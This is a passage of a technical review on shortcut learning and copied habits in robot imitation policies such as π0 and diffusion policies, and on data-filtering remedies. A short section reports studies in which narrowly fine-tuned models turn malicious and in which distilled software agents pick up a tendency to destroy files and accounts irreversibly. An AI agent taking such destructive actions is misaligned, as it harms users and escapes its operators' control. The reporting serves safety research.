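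The same thing happened on a real robot. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When the researchers swapped the cameras, the policy tended to ignore the instruction and choose the bag that had been paired with that camera position in the demonstrations.

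They repeated this kind of test and had people score videos of the rollouts, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none. The average score was 0.6, and only 20% of the swapped trials succeeded. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both sides, the average score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. Each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement is large. It suggests that a policy can learn from one object that the camera angle is irrelevant for others.

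The training data do not fully determine whether a policy learns the shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the Libero camera test with two tasks and several generalist policies. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. With the largest difference between the camera angles, they found:

| Policy | Success, original pairing | Success, swapped pairing | Followed the camera, swapped pairing |
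|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. It still failed 90% of the swapped tests, so avoiding a shortcut isn't enough to make a policy work in new conditions.

To find out why the policies differed, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction to the action module, one layer at a time. In the three policies they examined this way, visual information pushed the early layers towards the action that matched the camera. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this. In the policies that took the shortcut, the correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

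SmolVLA can also learn a shortcut from demonstrations. Gerigk and colleagues trained it on a real robot to put a cup on the left or the right, with 100 demonstrations for each side. The cup was always purple when it went left and green when it went right. When colour was the only cue, SmolVLA never followed it in trials with the colours swapped. After they added a blue towel to the background of every leftward demonstration, it followed the visual cues in 27.5% of the swapped trials, and the version with the older backbone did so in all of them. Both versions succeeded in every trial with the original pairing, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

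A policy can also learn to use nearby objects as cues. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, found that a robot may learn to focus on a bowl that always stood next to the coffee cup, and then can't make coffee when someone takes the bowl away. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other with six irrelevant cubes on the table. Performance dropped sharply when they removed the irrelevant cubes, even though the task was no harder. Neither experiment used a diffusion policy, but a diffusion policy trained on the same data could learn the same cues.

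### Shortcuts through the robot's own body

A policy can pick up a misleading cue from inputs other than the camera image. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine identified a problem they called causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. They tested it in simplified environments to which they had added a misleading variable. Their method trained a policy to work with many possible sets of causes, then tried these sets in the environment. If an observation has ten separate factors, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets.

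One common unintended behaviour is repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this *copycat problem*. A robot's action usually resembles its previous one. If an expert changes direction at only one step in 50, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right at 98% of training steps but misses every change of direction. In a related driving example, a policy that receives the car's speed learns to keep a stopped car stopped.

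Researchers still disagree about what causes such failures. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that some have blamed compounding error instead of causal confusion, and that each form of the problem has so far needed its own remedy unless developers keep asking an expert for corrections.

An experiment with the robot's joint and gripper readings distinguishes well between the two explanations. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all on a table 80 cm high. The policy received camera images and the position of its own gripper. It succeeded in all 30 trials at 80 cm, but in none of the 30 trials at 72 cm or the 30 at 90 cm.

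The researchers then shifted the height reading by the change in the table's height, so that the policy received the reading it would have had at 80 cm. They changed nothing else, and the policy succeeded in all 60 trials at the two new heights, which compounding error alone can't explain. The images therefore contained enough information to do the task, and the policy had failed because it associated particular gripper heights with particular movements.

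Without position readings, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials with the table at 72 cm and in 17 of 30 at 90 cm. With two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, it succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. The other designs Zhao and colleagues tested had the same weakness. At the new table heights, a diffusion policy failed every trial with position readings but succeeded in 86.7% without them.

More varied data helped the version with readings surprisingly little. Demonstrations at ten heights from 75 to 84 cm raised its success rate at 72 and 90 cm to only 11.7%, perhaps because both heights were still outside the training range.

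A policy without position readings has to output movements relative to the gripper's current position, because with absolute positions or joint angles it failed every test in a new place. It may also become more sensitive to the background. In a harder test at 100 cm, it failed every time when it used an overhead camera and succeeded every time when it used only the wrist cameras.

Other experiments suggest that position readings can be essential. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), removing them reduced the success rate on Libero's object tasks from 99.6% to 18.2% and on its long tasks from 85.2% to 2.0%. Without them, the policy still predicted the demonstrated actions about as accurately, but it failed when controlling the robot, especially around the grasp. When the researchers restarted failed rollouts from just before the grasp, the policy with readings completed 94.4% of them and the one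 without completed 5.6%.

Zhao and colleagues found no such loss on Libero, where π0 averaged 93.8% with readings and 94.5% without. The two projects used different policies, and it isn't clear which difference matters. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the wider evidence as similarly divided and attributes this to differences in models, data and test procedures. So the readings can't be treated as simply irrelevant. A robot needs to know where its gripper is, but it shouldn't use that position to guess where the cup is.

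A policy can also use the readings to track its progress through a task. If the cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the saucer, such a policy may still lower the empty gripper over the saucer and open it, because the arm is in the right place for that step. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) raises the related concern that a two-armed robot's starting pose may determine which action the policy chooses.

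Diffusion policies seem to make less use of past actions than one might expect. Torne and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the one before. They did this once on expert demonstrations, where its error was $\epsilon_{\text{expert}}$, and once on rollouts of a policy, where its error was $\epsilon_{\text{policy}}$. They then calculated

$$R=\frac{\epsilon_{\text{expert}}}{\epsilon_{\text{policy}}}$$

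A value above 1 suggests that the policy is copying its previous action, because each action is easier to predict from the one before it than in the expert's demonstrations. On three RoboMimic tasks, regression policies generally had values above 1. Diffusion policies had values far below 1, and the link between successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

This doesn't necessarily mean that diffusion policies ignore their history, because random sampling could also lower $R$ by making successive actions less consistent. But it does suggest that developers who switch from regression to diffusion may replace the risk that a policy keeps doing what it was doing with the risk that it switches from one operator's strategy to another's halfway through a task.

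A similar shortcut can appear when an operator corrects a robot that is already in use. Guo, Dong and colleagues consider a small network that learns to adjust the actions of a frozen policy. Its training target is the difference between the operator's action $a_h$ and the policy's action $a_b$. If the small network also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can output

$$\Delta = f(o)-a_b$$

where $f(o)$ is its own guess at the operator's action. The robot then executes $a_b+\Delta=f(o)$, so the frozen policy no longer has any influence, and the small network has to learn the whole movement from a few corrections. The researchers prove that training in this way is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning, however much data there is. Their solution is to withhold $a_b$ from the small network. In a real socket-insertion task, two hours of corrections with this method raised π0.5's success rate from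 10.0% to 53.3%.

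## Do unintended behaviours learned on one task carry over to others?

Some unintended behaviours probably do carry over, but there seems to be no direct test with a diffusion policy. Experiments on robot policies show that a single internal change can shift movements the same way on many tasks, and that a network trained to correct performance on two tasks can ruin performance on others. The clearest cases of harmful behaviour spreading come from models that write text or operate software.

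### What would count as carry-over

Suppose the laboratory takes a generalist policy that can already put books on a shelf and fine-tunes it on the 50 cup demonstrations, in which the operator always pauses above the saucer. The policy might now pause in front of the shelf too, although nobody recorded a pause there.

To measure this, one could fine-tune the same policy twice, once on the original demonstrations, $D^+$, and once on copies with the pause cut out, $D^-$. If $r_B(D)$ is the share of shelf rollouts that contain the pause after fine-tuning on $D$, the carry-over is

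$$C = r_B(D^+) - r_B(D^-)$$

If the arm pauses at the shelf in 30% of rollouts after fine-tuning on the original demonstrations and in 5% after fine-tuning on the edited ones, the carry-over is 25 percentage points. The comparison with the edited demonstrations is needed because fine-tuning often makes a policy worse at other tasks, and that alone may make it hesitate. The policies that went for a Coke can when told to move a spoon may be an example of carry-over, but nobody compared them with policies trained without the can.

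### How a habit could spread

A generalist policy uses the same weights for every task, so a habit could spread in at least three ways:

- *A shared action module.* If the habit depends on what the arm is doing, such as lowering an object, it should appear on other tasks with a similar movement, even in scenes that look quite different.
- *Shared visual features.* If the habit depends on what the camera shows, it should appear in scenes that look alike. A policy that learned to steer by the blue napkin might put a book down beside the napkin but behave normally on a table without one.
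- *A shared internal direction.* A network's activations are lists of numbers, and adding the same list to them can change behaviour in a consistent way, for example by slowing the arm. If fine-tuning makes such a change whatever the input, nearly every task should slow down.

A single training step in a single layer shows what these routes have in common. Suppose the layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. After a cup example with input $x_A$, gradient descent changes the weights by $\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,x_A^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For an input $x_B$ from the shelf task, the output then changes by

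$$\Delta W\,x_B = -\eta\,(x_A\cdot x_B)\,g$$

Training on the cup example shifts the layer's output along $g$ on both tasks, but by different amounts. If both inputs have length 1, the shift on the shelf task is 80% as large as on the cup task when their dot product is 0.8, and 5% as large when it is 0.05. A habit should therefore spread more when the network represents the two tasks more similarly. This is only a rough guide, because real fine-tuning involves many steps and many layers.

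### Are internal features tied to one demonstration?

Researchers can look for this similarity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a policy's activations as a combination of a few "features". People can often tell what a feature responds to. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained such networks on π0.5 and on OpenVLA, an older generalist policy. One of their measures is the share of demonstrations in which feature $j$ becomes active at least once:

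$$c_j=\frac{|E_j^+|}{|E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all demonstrations and $E_j^+$ is the set in which the feature is active. A feature that is active in one demonstration in 500 has a coverage of 0.2%. The features the team classed as general typically had a coverage of 20–90%.

The large majority of features matched memorised sequences from particular demonstrations. But some responded to events such as grasping across many scenes, and strengthening them had consistent effects on different tasks. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also treats features for grasping, lifting and placing as general. A pause may be more likely to carry over to other tasks if the policy has linked it to placing an object than if it has linked it to one memorised demonstration.

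Swann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on small datasets disproportionately increases memorisation. Memorisation might confine many unintended behaviours to scenes like those in the demonstrations, but this is not much protection, because a policy that memorises can also replay a demonstration in the wrong scene.

OpenVLA seems to use some of the same neurons to represent speed across tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found neurons in the model associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". They held these neurons at fixed values during ten simulated tasks, with ten rollouts per task. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they fixed the "fast" neurons than when they fixed the "slow" ones, although the effect varied a lot between settings. If fine-tuning on a slow operator's demonstrations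 changed the activity of neurons like these, the robot could slow down on other tasks too.

The same researchers took a version of π0 that represents actions as symbols and compared it before and after fine-tuning on the DROID dataset. The largest changes they found concerned these symbols, with the policy coming to favour those common in the new data over others. The policy uses the same symbols for every task. Policies that generate actions by diffusion have no such symbols, but their action module is also shared across tasks.

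A behaviour can also depend on very little data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) found that a policy's ability to recover from failures came from fewer than 1.4% of the tokens in its fine-tuning data. Masking those tokens during training removed the behaviour. An unwanted behaviour could presumably come from equally little data.

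### Replaying a movement in the wrong scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activations in the action module of the policy π0.5 during one task, then inserted them while the policy saw a different scene and had an instruction for a different task. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the instructed task in only 2.6%. Inserting random changes of the same size did not steer the robot this way.

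On a real arm, inserting the activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 rollouts for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the two tasks reversed. Without the inserted activations, the arm never performed the recorded task in 49 rollouts. The movement was tied to a place rather than an object. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on empty air.

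The effect was weaker in other policies, with corresponding figures of 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T. GR00T's figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared gripper velocities instead of commands. In SmolVLA, activations inserted into the action module usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while those inserted into the vision-language part tended to make it stall.

These experiments show that π0.5's action module can carry out a movement where it makes no sense. Because the researchers inserted the activations themselves, the experiments do not show that fine-tuning would trigger the movement on another task. If π0.5 stores habits in the same way, the arm might pause wherever it passes the place where the saucer used to be, rather than in front of the shelf.

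Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, also found that the action module is the sensitive part of π0.5. Editing single features in the vision-language backbone barely affected success, but edits in the action module made the policy collapse under nearly every method of choosing features by their activity. A general collapse is weak evidence about whether one particular habit would spread, but it suggests that changes to this module are hard to confine.

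### The same push on other tasks

The best evidence for a shared internal direction comes from an experiment in steering a policy while it runs. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, left the policy's weights alone and added learned offsets $b_k$ to the action module's activations $h_\tau$ at every denoising step:

$$h_\tau \leftarrow h_\tau+\sum_{k=1}^{64}\alpha_k b_k$$

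The numbers $\alpha_k$ set the strength of each offset. The team learned the offsets from existing demonstrations, without labels. Training favoured offsets that each changed the policy's predictions in the same way across scenes, and differently from the other offsets.

To see whether a correction for one task has the same effect on another, they took 83 moments from 27 simulated tasks on which π0.5 was failing. For each moment, they found strengths that brought the predicted end of the movement within 2 cm of the right target. They then applied the same strengths to moments from other tasks, which gave 6,616 pairs. For comparison, they did the same with changes to the policy's starting noise:

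| Effect on the other task | Learned offsets | Changed starting noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper shifts in nearly the same direction | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Shift is within 20% of the original size | 96.5% | 31.4% |
| Shift differs from the original by less than 2 cm | 99.1% | 35.5% |

So a fixed change inside a flow-matching policy can have almost the same effect on its motion in nearly any of these tasks. But the researchers trained the offsets to have a consistent effect, and fine-tuning on cup demonstrations doesn't train for that. Random offsets of the same size moved the gripper by a median of 2.8 mm, compared with 28.3 mm for the learned ones. The test also covered only predicted movements at selected moments, not whole rollouts.

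Gökmen and colleagues steered π0.5 towards the correct object or destination in full rollouts of altered Libero tasks. Steering raised the success rate from 26.6% to 45.6% when objects had changed places, but lowered it from 96.4% to 84.1% when only the wording of the instruction had changed and the policy already did well without steering.

### Corrections that ruin other tasks

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, studied a small network that edits a policy's actions before the robot executes them. The underlying policy, a version of OpenVLA that predicts actions by regression, had already been through fine-tuning on all 130 Libero tasks, and its weights stayed fixed. The editing network learned by reinforcement learning on 2, 16 or 112 of these tasks. The researchers then tested it on 18 others. They counted a rollout as rescued if only the edited policy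 succeeded, and as harmed if only the original policy did:

| Tasks used to train the editor | Success on those tasks | Success on 18 other tasks, before and after | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.5% | 23.3% → 1.0% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| 16 | 85.6% | 23.8% → 23.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 112 | 93.6% | 23.3% → 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |

The two-task editor's benefits did not transfer to the other tasks, but it kept editing actions there and turned nearly all of the original policy's successes into failures. Training on more tasks helped a lot but did not eliminate the harm. Two other versions of the 112-task editor, which were penalised for departing from the original actions, harmed 4.9% and 6.2% of rollouts. By comparison, running the original policy twice "harmed" 2.0% by chance.

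Much of what the 112-task editor in the table had learned was a constant correction. When the team replaced its edits with the same average correction at every decision, success on the other tasks fell by only 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. The same replacement lowered success by 12.0 and 18.1 points for the two penalised versions, so they relied more on the current situation. Changing the instruction moved success by at most 1.7 points for any of the three, so the instruction did little to limit a correction to its intended task.

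Some evidence also supports the visual route. The 112-task editor in the table rescued 44.5% of rollouts on tasks whose scene had appeared in its training, and 27.3% on tasks in new scenes. However, when the researchers tested 16-task editors on 96 further tasks, this gap was at most 3.5 points.

The same harm appeared with a different policy and simulator. An editor trained on four two-armed tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1%, but lowered success on 12 other tasks from 71.0% to 25.2%. All of these experiments were in simulation. They also had no equivalent of the edited cup demonstrations, so some of the harm may be general disruption rather than a specific habit that spread.

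The steering and correction results seem to conflict because they measure different things. Gökmen and colleagues checked whether the gripper shifted the same way, while Huang and colleagues checked whether the robot completed the task. Suppose an editor learns to push the gripper 3 cm to the left because the arm always stopped too far to the right of the saucer. On the shelf task, the same push could knock the book against the frame, so success would drop even though the movement had transferred perfectly. Training on 112 tasks penalises a push that suits only a few of them, which would explain why broader training transfers better.

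The success rate on new tasks, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show that a habit is limited to the task on which it was learned. A policy that succeeds in putting the book away could still pause at the shelf.

### Evidence from text and software

Language models fine-tuned only to write insecure code have given malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it 250 questions about unrelated images. Another AI model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 afterwards.

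When only 10% of the examples were harmful, the score was still 39.1. The paper gives the same score and margin of error for a smaller LoRA adapter trained entirely on harmful examples, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. On questions without images, the model trained only on harmful examples scored 41.2. The behaviour spread further when the test, like the training, included pictures, as one would expect if shared visual features contributed.

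Gulati and Raval also argue that the harmful behaviour occupies a small part of the model's internal space, because ten directions account for 60–70% of the variation in its activations. But they analysed the fine-tuned model's activations, not the changes fine-tuning made to them. Harmless activations might be just as concentrated, so the result is weak evidence for a shared harmful direction.

A model can also pick up a behaviour from another model's data even when the data never show that behaviour. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a software agent to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out 400 safe tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every run that mentioned deletion or a similar action and trained a second agent on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the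 second agent chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

In a more realistic test, where the agent could look at files and account details before acting, it irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. The researchers also trained a control agent on runs by a teacher that had learned reversible actions instead of deletion. This is similar to comparing the original and edited cup demonstrations. They found that part of the effect came from this kind of training in general. That part disappeared when agents could investigate first, but the part specific to deletion remained.

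The filter itself may have left information about the behaviour in the data, because the surviving runs were an unusual selection. It kept between 64 and 245 of the deleting agent's 400 runs, but at least 397 of each control agent's. The result matters most for robot developers who train one policy on another's rollouts, as Chen and colleagues did for inserting a connector. It is less relevant to demonstrations by people, since earlier work found this kind of hidden transfer mainly between copies of the same model, although Dang and colleagues also saw it between two different models.

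### What differs when the output is motion

A language model is trained on harmful and harmless text about almost every subject, so it may already represent what harmful answers have in common. Fine-tuning can strengthen that representation and so affect the model's answers on every subject. Robot demonstrations contain few deliberately harmful movements, so a policy may have no comparable representation of harmful motion to strengthen.

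Movements on different tasks share physical properties, such as speed, height, grip force and waiting. Habits involving these properties are probably the most likely to carry over, and the results for "fast" and "slow" neurons are consistent with this. Those results also show that concepts from language can still influence motion in a policy that outputs only motion. A generalist policy built on a vision-language model with harmful tendencies might therefore be affected by those tendencies, although none of these studies tested that.

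Carry-over is also harder to recognise in motion than in text, because whether a movement is harmful often depends on the task. A judge can usually tell that a racist answer is harmful without knowing which task the model learned it from. But an operator can safely set down an empty plastic cup briskly, and a policy that copies this passes every test on the cup task. The same movement is dangerous if the policy later uses it to set down a full glass.

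## Can unintended behaviours be kept out by choosing the data or changing the training?

Developers can keep many shortcuts out, especially when they know which cue to worry about. They can record each task in varied scenes, remove demonstrations that lead to failures, or train the network to rely less on the background. Copied habits are harder to keep out, because most of these methods don't change the demonstrated movements.

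### Vary the scene independently of the task

A shortcut can form only if something irrelevant in the scene predicts the right action, a relationship the mutual-information score measures. A laboratory should therefore arrange the irrelevant parts of the scene independently of the task. If a saucer and a napkin can each be on the left or the right, a laboratory collecting 48 demonstrations can record each of the four combinations 12 times, so that the napkin's position doesn't predict the saucer's. Tossing a coin for each position is almost as good, although it typically leaves a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{48}\approx 0.14$.

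Even three saucer positions, four tablecloths and five camera angles make 60 combinations, more than the 50 demonstrations in the cup example. Xing and colleagues advise developers to fix the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and to vary the others systematically. A laboratory that never moves its camera can fix it in place and vary the tablecloths instead, but it shouldn't expect the policy to work if the camera later moves.

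When recordings come from several sites, the sites should share at least the most important factors. Xing and colleagues recommend "bridge" demonstrations, such as their recordings of the third object from both camera positions, which stopped π0 from choosing a bag by the camera angle. They also note that the developers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided the Open X-Embodiment collection and built more controlled datasets, fixing some factors and varying others. This fits the advice but doesn't test it, because those policies differ from earlier ones in many other ways.

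The number of different places seems to matter more than the number of recordings in each. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained diffusion policies on data from varying numbers of environments and objects. The shortfall from a perfect score in new environments fell roughly as a power law:

$$1-S\approx c\,N^{-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the score as a fraction of the maximum, $N$ is the number of training environments, and $c$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $\beta$ were 0.5, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall from the maximum score. Further demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new environments with new objects. Physical Intelligence found a similar trend for π0.5 in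 2025. After training in about 100 homes, the policy did roughly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained on data from the test homes.

These results measure task success, and a policy can succeed in a hundred homes while pausing in all of them. If one operator records all the demonstrations, recording in new rooms won't dilute that operator's habits. Using several operators might, provided that each of them records every task. Otherwise the policy can learn an operator's pause as part of the task that operator recorded.

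### When edited images can replace new recordings

Developers can also safely edit the images they already have, as long as the demonstrated action would still be right in the edited scene. For example, a program can change the colour of the tablecloth and keep the recorded commands, because the arm should move the same way whatever the colour. If the program moved the saucer in the images but kept the commands, the arm would learn to miss the saucer.

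Xing and colleagues tried this with the two bags filmed from opposite sides, using an image generator to redraw every frame from the other camera's position. In tests with the cameras swapped, π0's success rose from 20% to 55%, and its shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15. New demonstrations of the third object had raised success to 75%, so the synthetic views achieved almost two thirds of that gain without more recording. In a separate real-robot test, swapping objects between images lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. The same kind of edit helped less in a simulator, where the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68.

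Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, studied how much generated data to add. Their program edits the first frame of a recording to match a written request, such as one for a new background or dusk lighting. A video generator then redraws the rest from all the robot's cameras, following the outlines in the original video so that the movement stays the same.

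They trained π0 to fold clothes on different mixtures of real and generated recordings. Their robustness score compares the policy's action errors with those of a policy trained on real data alone. It rises as errors in unfamiliar scenes fall, and it drops if errors in familiar scenes grow. They also looked for a way to choose the mixture before training. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the program finds the direction $w$ in which these lists $f$ vary most. It then calculates a signal-to-noise ratio:

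$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{|\,\mathbb{E}[f^\top w]\,|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f^\top w]}}$$

| Generated recordings per real one | Signal-to-noise ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

Adding more generated data eventually did harm, but the harm did not increase steadily. The ratio is a rough guide at best. It correctly identified the bad mixture with three generated recordings per real one, but its value was almost the same with five generated recordings per real one as with none, even though the robustness scores for those two mixtures were far apart.

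Tong and colleagues then tested the mixture with the highest ratio, one generated recording per real one, on a real robot. A diffusion policy trained only on real data picked up a toy in 55% of trials in familiar scenes and in none with a new background. Adding the generated recordings raised its success rate to 70% in familiar scenes and 85% with new backgrounds. On the same task, π0 improved from 5% to 85% with new backgrounds. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the diffusion policy's gain in familiar scenes could be chance, but the gains with new backgrounds are far too large to be chance. The robot tests compared this mixture only with real data alone, so they show that generated recordings help, but not whether the exact proportion matters.

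Training on edited images probably makes copied habits worse, if anything. An edited recording contains the same commands as the original, so if the operator paused above the saucer, the arm also pauses in every copy. The pause then appears against many backgrounds in the training data, which makes the policy more likely to learn it as part of the task.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

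Developers can remove demonstrations that harm the policy instead of adding data. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's chance of success, without retraining the policy for each one.

They give a rollout $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The average over many rollouts is the expected return $J$, so a policy that succeeds 44% of the time has $J=0.44-0.56=-0.12$. Now suppose that training gives one demonstration $\xi$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The *influence* of the demonstration is the rate at which $J$ changes:

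$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla_\theta J^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\xi)$$

Here $\ell(\xi)$ is the policy's average imitation loss on the demonstration, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi)$ describes how the trained parameters would shift if the demonstration were given more weight in training. Multiplying it by $\nabla_\theta J$ shows whether that shift would make success more or less likely.

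The difficulty is $\nabla_\theta J$, because success depends on friction, collisions and everything else in the room, and nobody has a formula for those. Agia and colleagues use a standard result from reinforcement learning. The parameters affect a rollout only through the probabilities of the policy's actions, so

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid o')\Big]$$

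where $o'$ and $a'$ are the observations and actions in the rollout. One can estimate this average by running the robot and noting which rollouts succeed. Substituting it into the first formula gives

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(o,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\Big]$$

for demonstrations of $T$ steps. Each $\Psi_a$ measures how much more likely one action in the rollout would become if one step of the demonstration had more weight in training. A demonstration gains credit for supporting the actions in successful rollouts and loses it for supporting the actions in failed ones.

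Suppose there are only two rollouts with the cup, and for one demonstration the double sum divided by $T$ is 3 in the successful rollout and 5 in the failed one. The demonstration's estimated influence is $\Psi=(3-5)/2=-1$, so removing it from a set of $n$ demonstrations should change $J$ by about $-\Psi/n$, an increase of $1/n$. CUPID ranks all the demonstrations by estimated influence, discards as many of the lowest as the developer chooses, and trains a new policy on the rest.

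Diffusion policies require a further approximation because they produce each action through many denoising steps, which makes its probability hard to calculate. Agia and colleagues first tried the denoising loss as a substitute, but the demonstrations it identified as influential rarely resembled the rollout. They got better results by replacing both the log-probability and the training loss with the average squared size of the network's predicted noise. Earlier work on image generators had found that this measure, though unintuitive, tracks the effect of removing training examples more closely than the denoising loss does.

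### The bookshelf experiment

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a shortcut they had built into the data. A robot arm had to take a particular book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the arm could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the upper book did not fall. The 120 demonstrations were divided as follows:

| Target book | Background | Correct movement | Demonstrations |
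|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Each movement appears 60 times, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show the horizontal pull. A policy can therefore do fairly well in training by relying on the background and ignoring the book on top.

The researchers trained a diffusion policy on about nine tenths of these demonstrations and tested it in front of the white background, with small changes to the other books on the shelves. It succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. It often pulled the target book out horizontally when another book lay on top, which made the top book fall. They then used 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and filtering left a more balanced dataset. The retrained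 policy succeeded in 84% of rollouts.

Every demonstration that CUPID removed showed a correct way to take out a book. Someone checking the recordings one by one would have had no reason to reject them, because the problem was how often the movement and the background occurred together.

Other ways of filtering did much worse. DemInf, which favours demonstrations with predictable movements, rated the horizontal pulls higher because they varied less. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish states in failed rollouts from states in successful ones. Since the failures involved a stacked book, the classifier apparently learned to associate the stacked book itself with failure. Removing demonstrations on that basis would discard vertical pulls and strengthen the shortcut.

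CUPID can also remove a copied strategy. In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and put it down in a better position. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but could not be seen from outside. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. These failures alone were enough for CUPID to lower the scores of the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it chose succeeded in 84–88% of rollouts.

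Data filtered using one policy can also help another. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on datasets chosen with a small diffusion policy, and it did better at tucking the bin and at tying a rope in a figure of eight. Without filtering, π0's broad pretraining did not prevent it from learning the poor strategies. A laboratory could therefore score its 50 demonstrations with a small network and fine-tune the large one only on those it keeps.

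### What CUPID needs and what it misses

CUPID needs a trained policy, a set of rollouts and a judgement of whether each rollout succeeded. In simulation, its ranking of the demonstrations settled after 25–50 rollouts on two tasks and 50–100 on a harder one. With fewer rollouts, the scores can be noisy. Scoring every demonstration takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is a serious obstacle for large datasets.

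The developer also has to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and the right number varies a lot between tasks. On a simulated lifting task with 300 demonstrations, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On a square-nut fitting task, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it can misjudge a group of demonstrations that make each other redundant.

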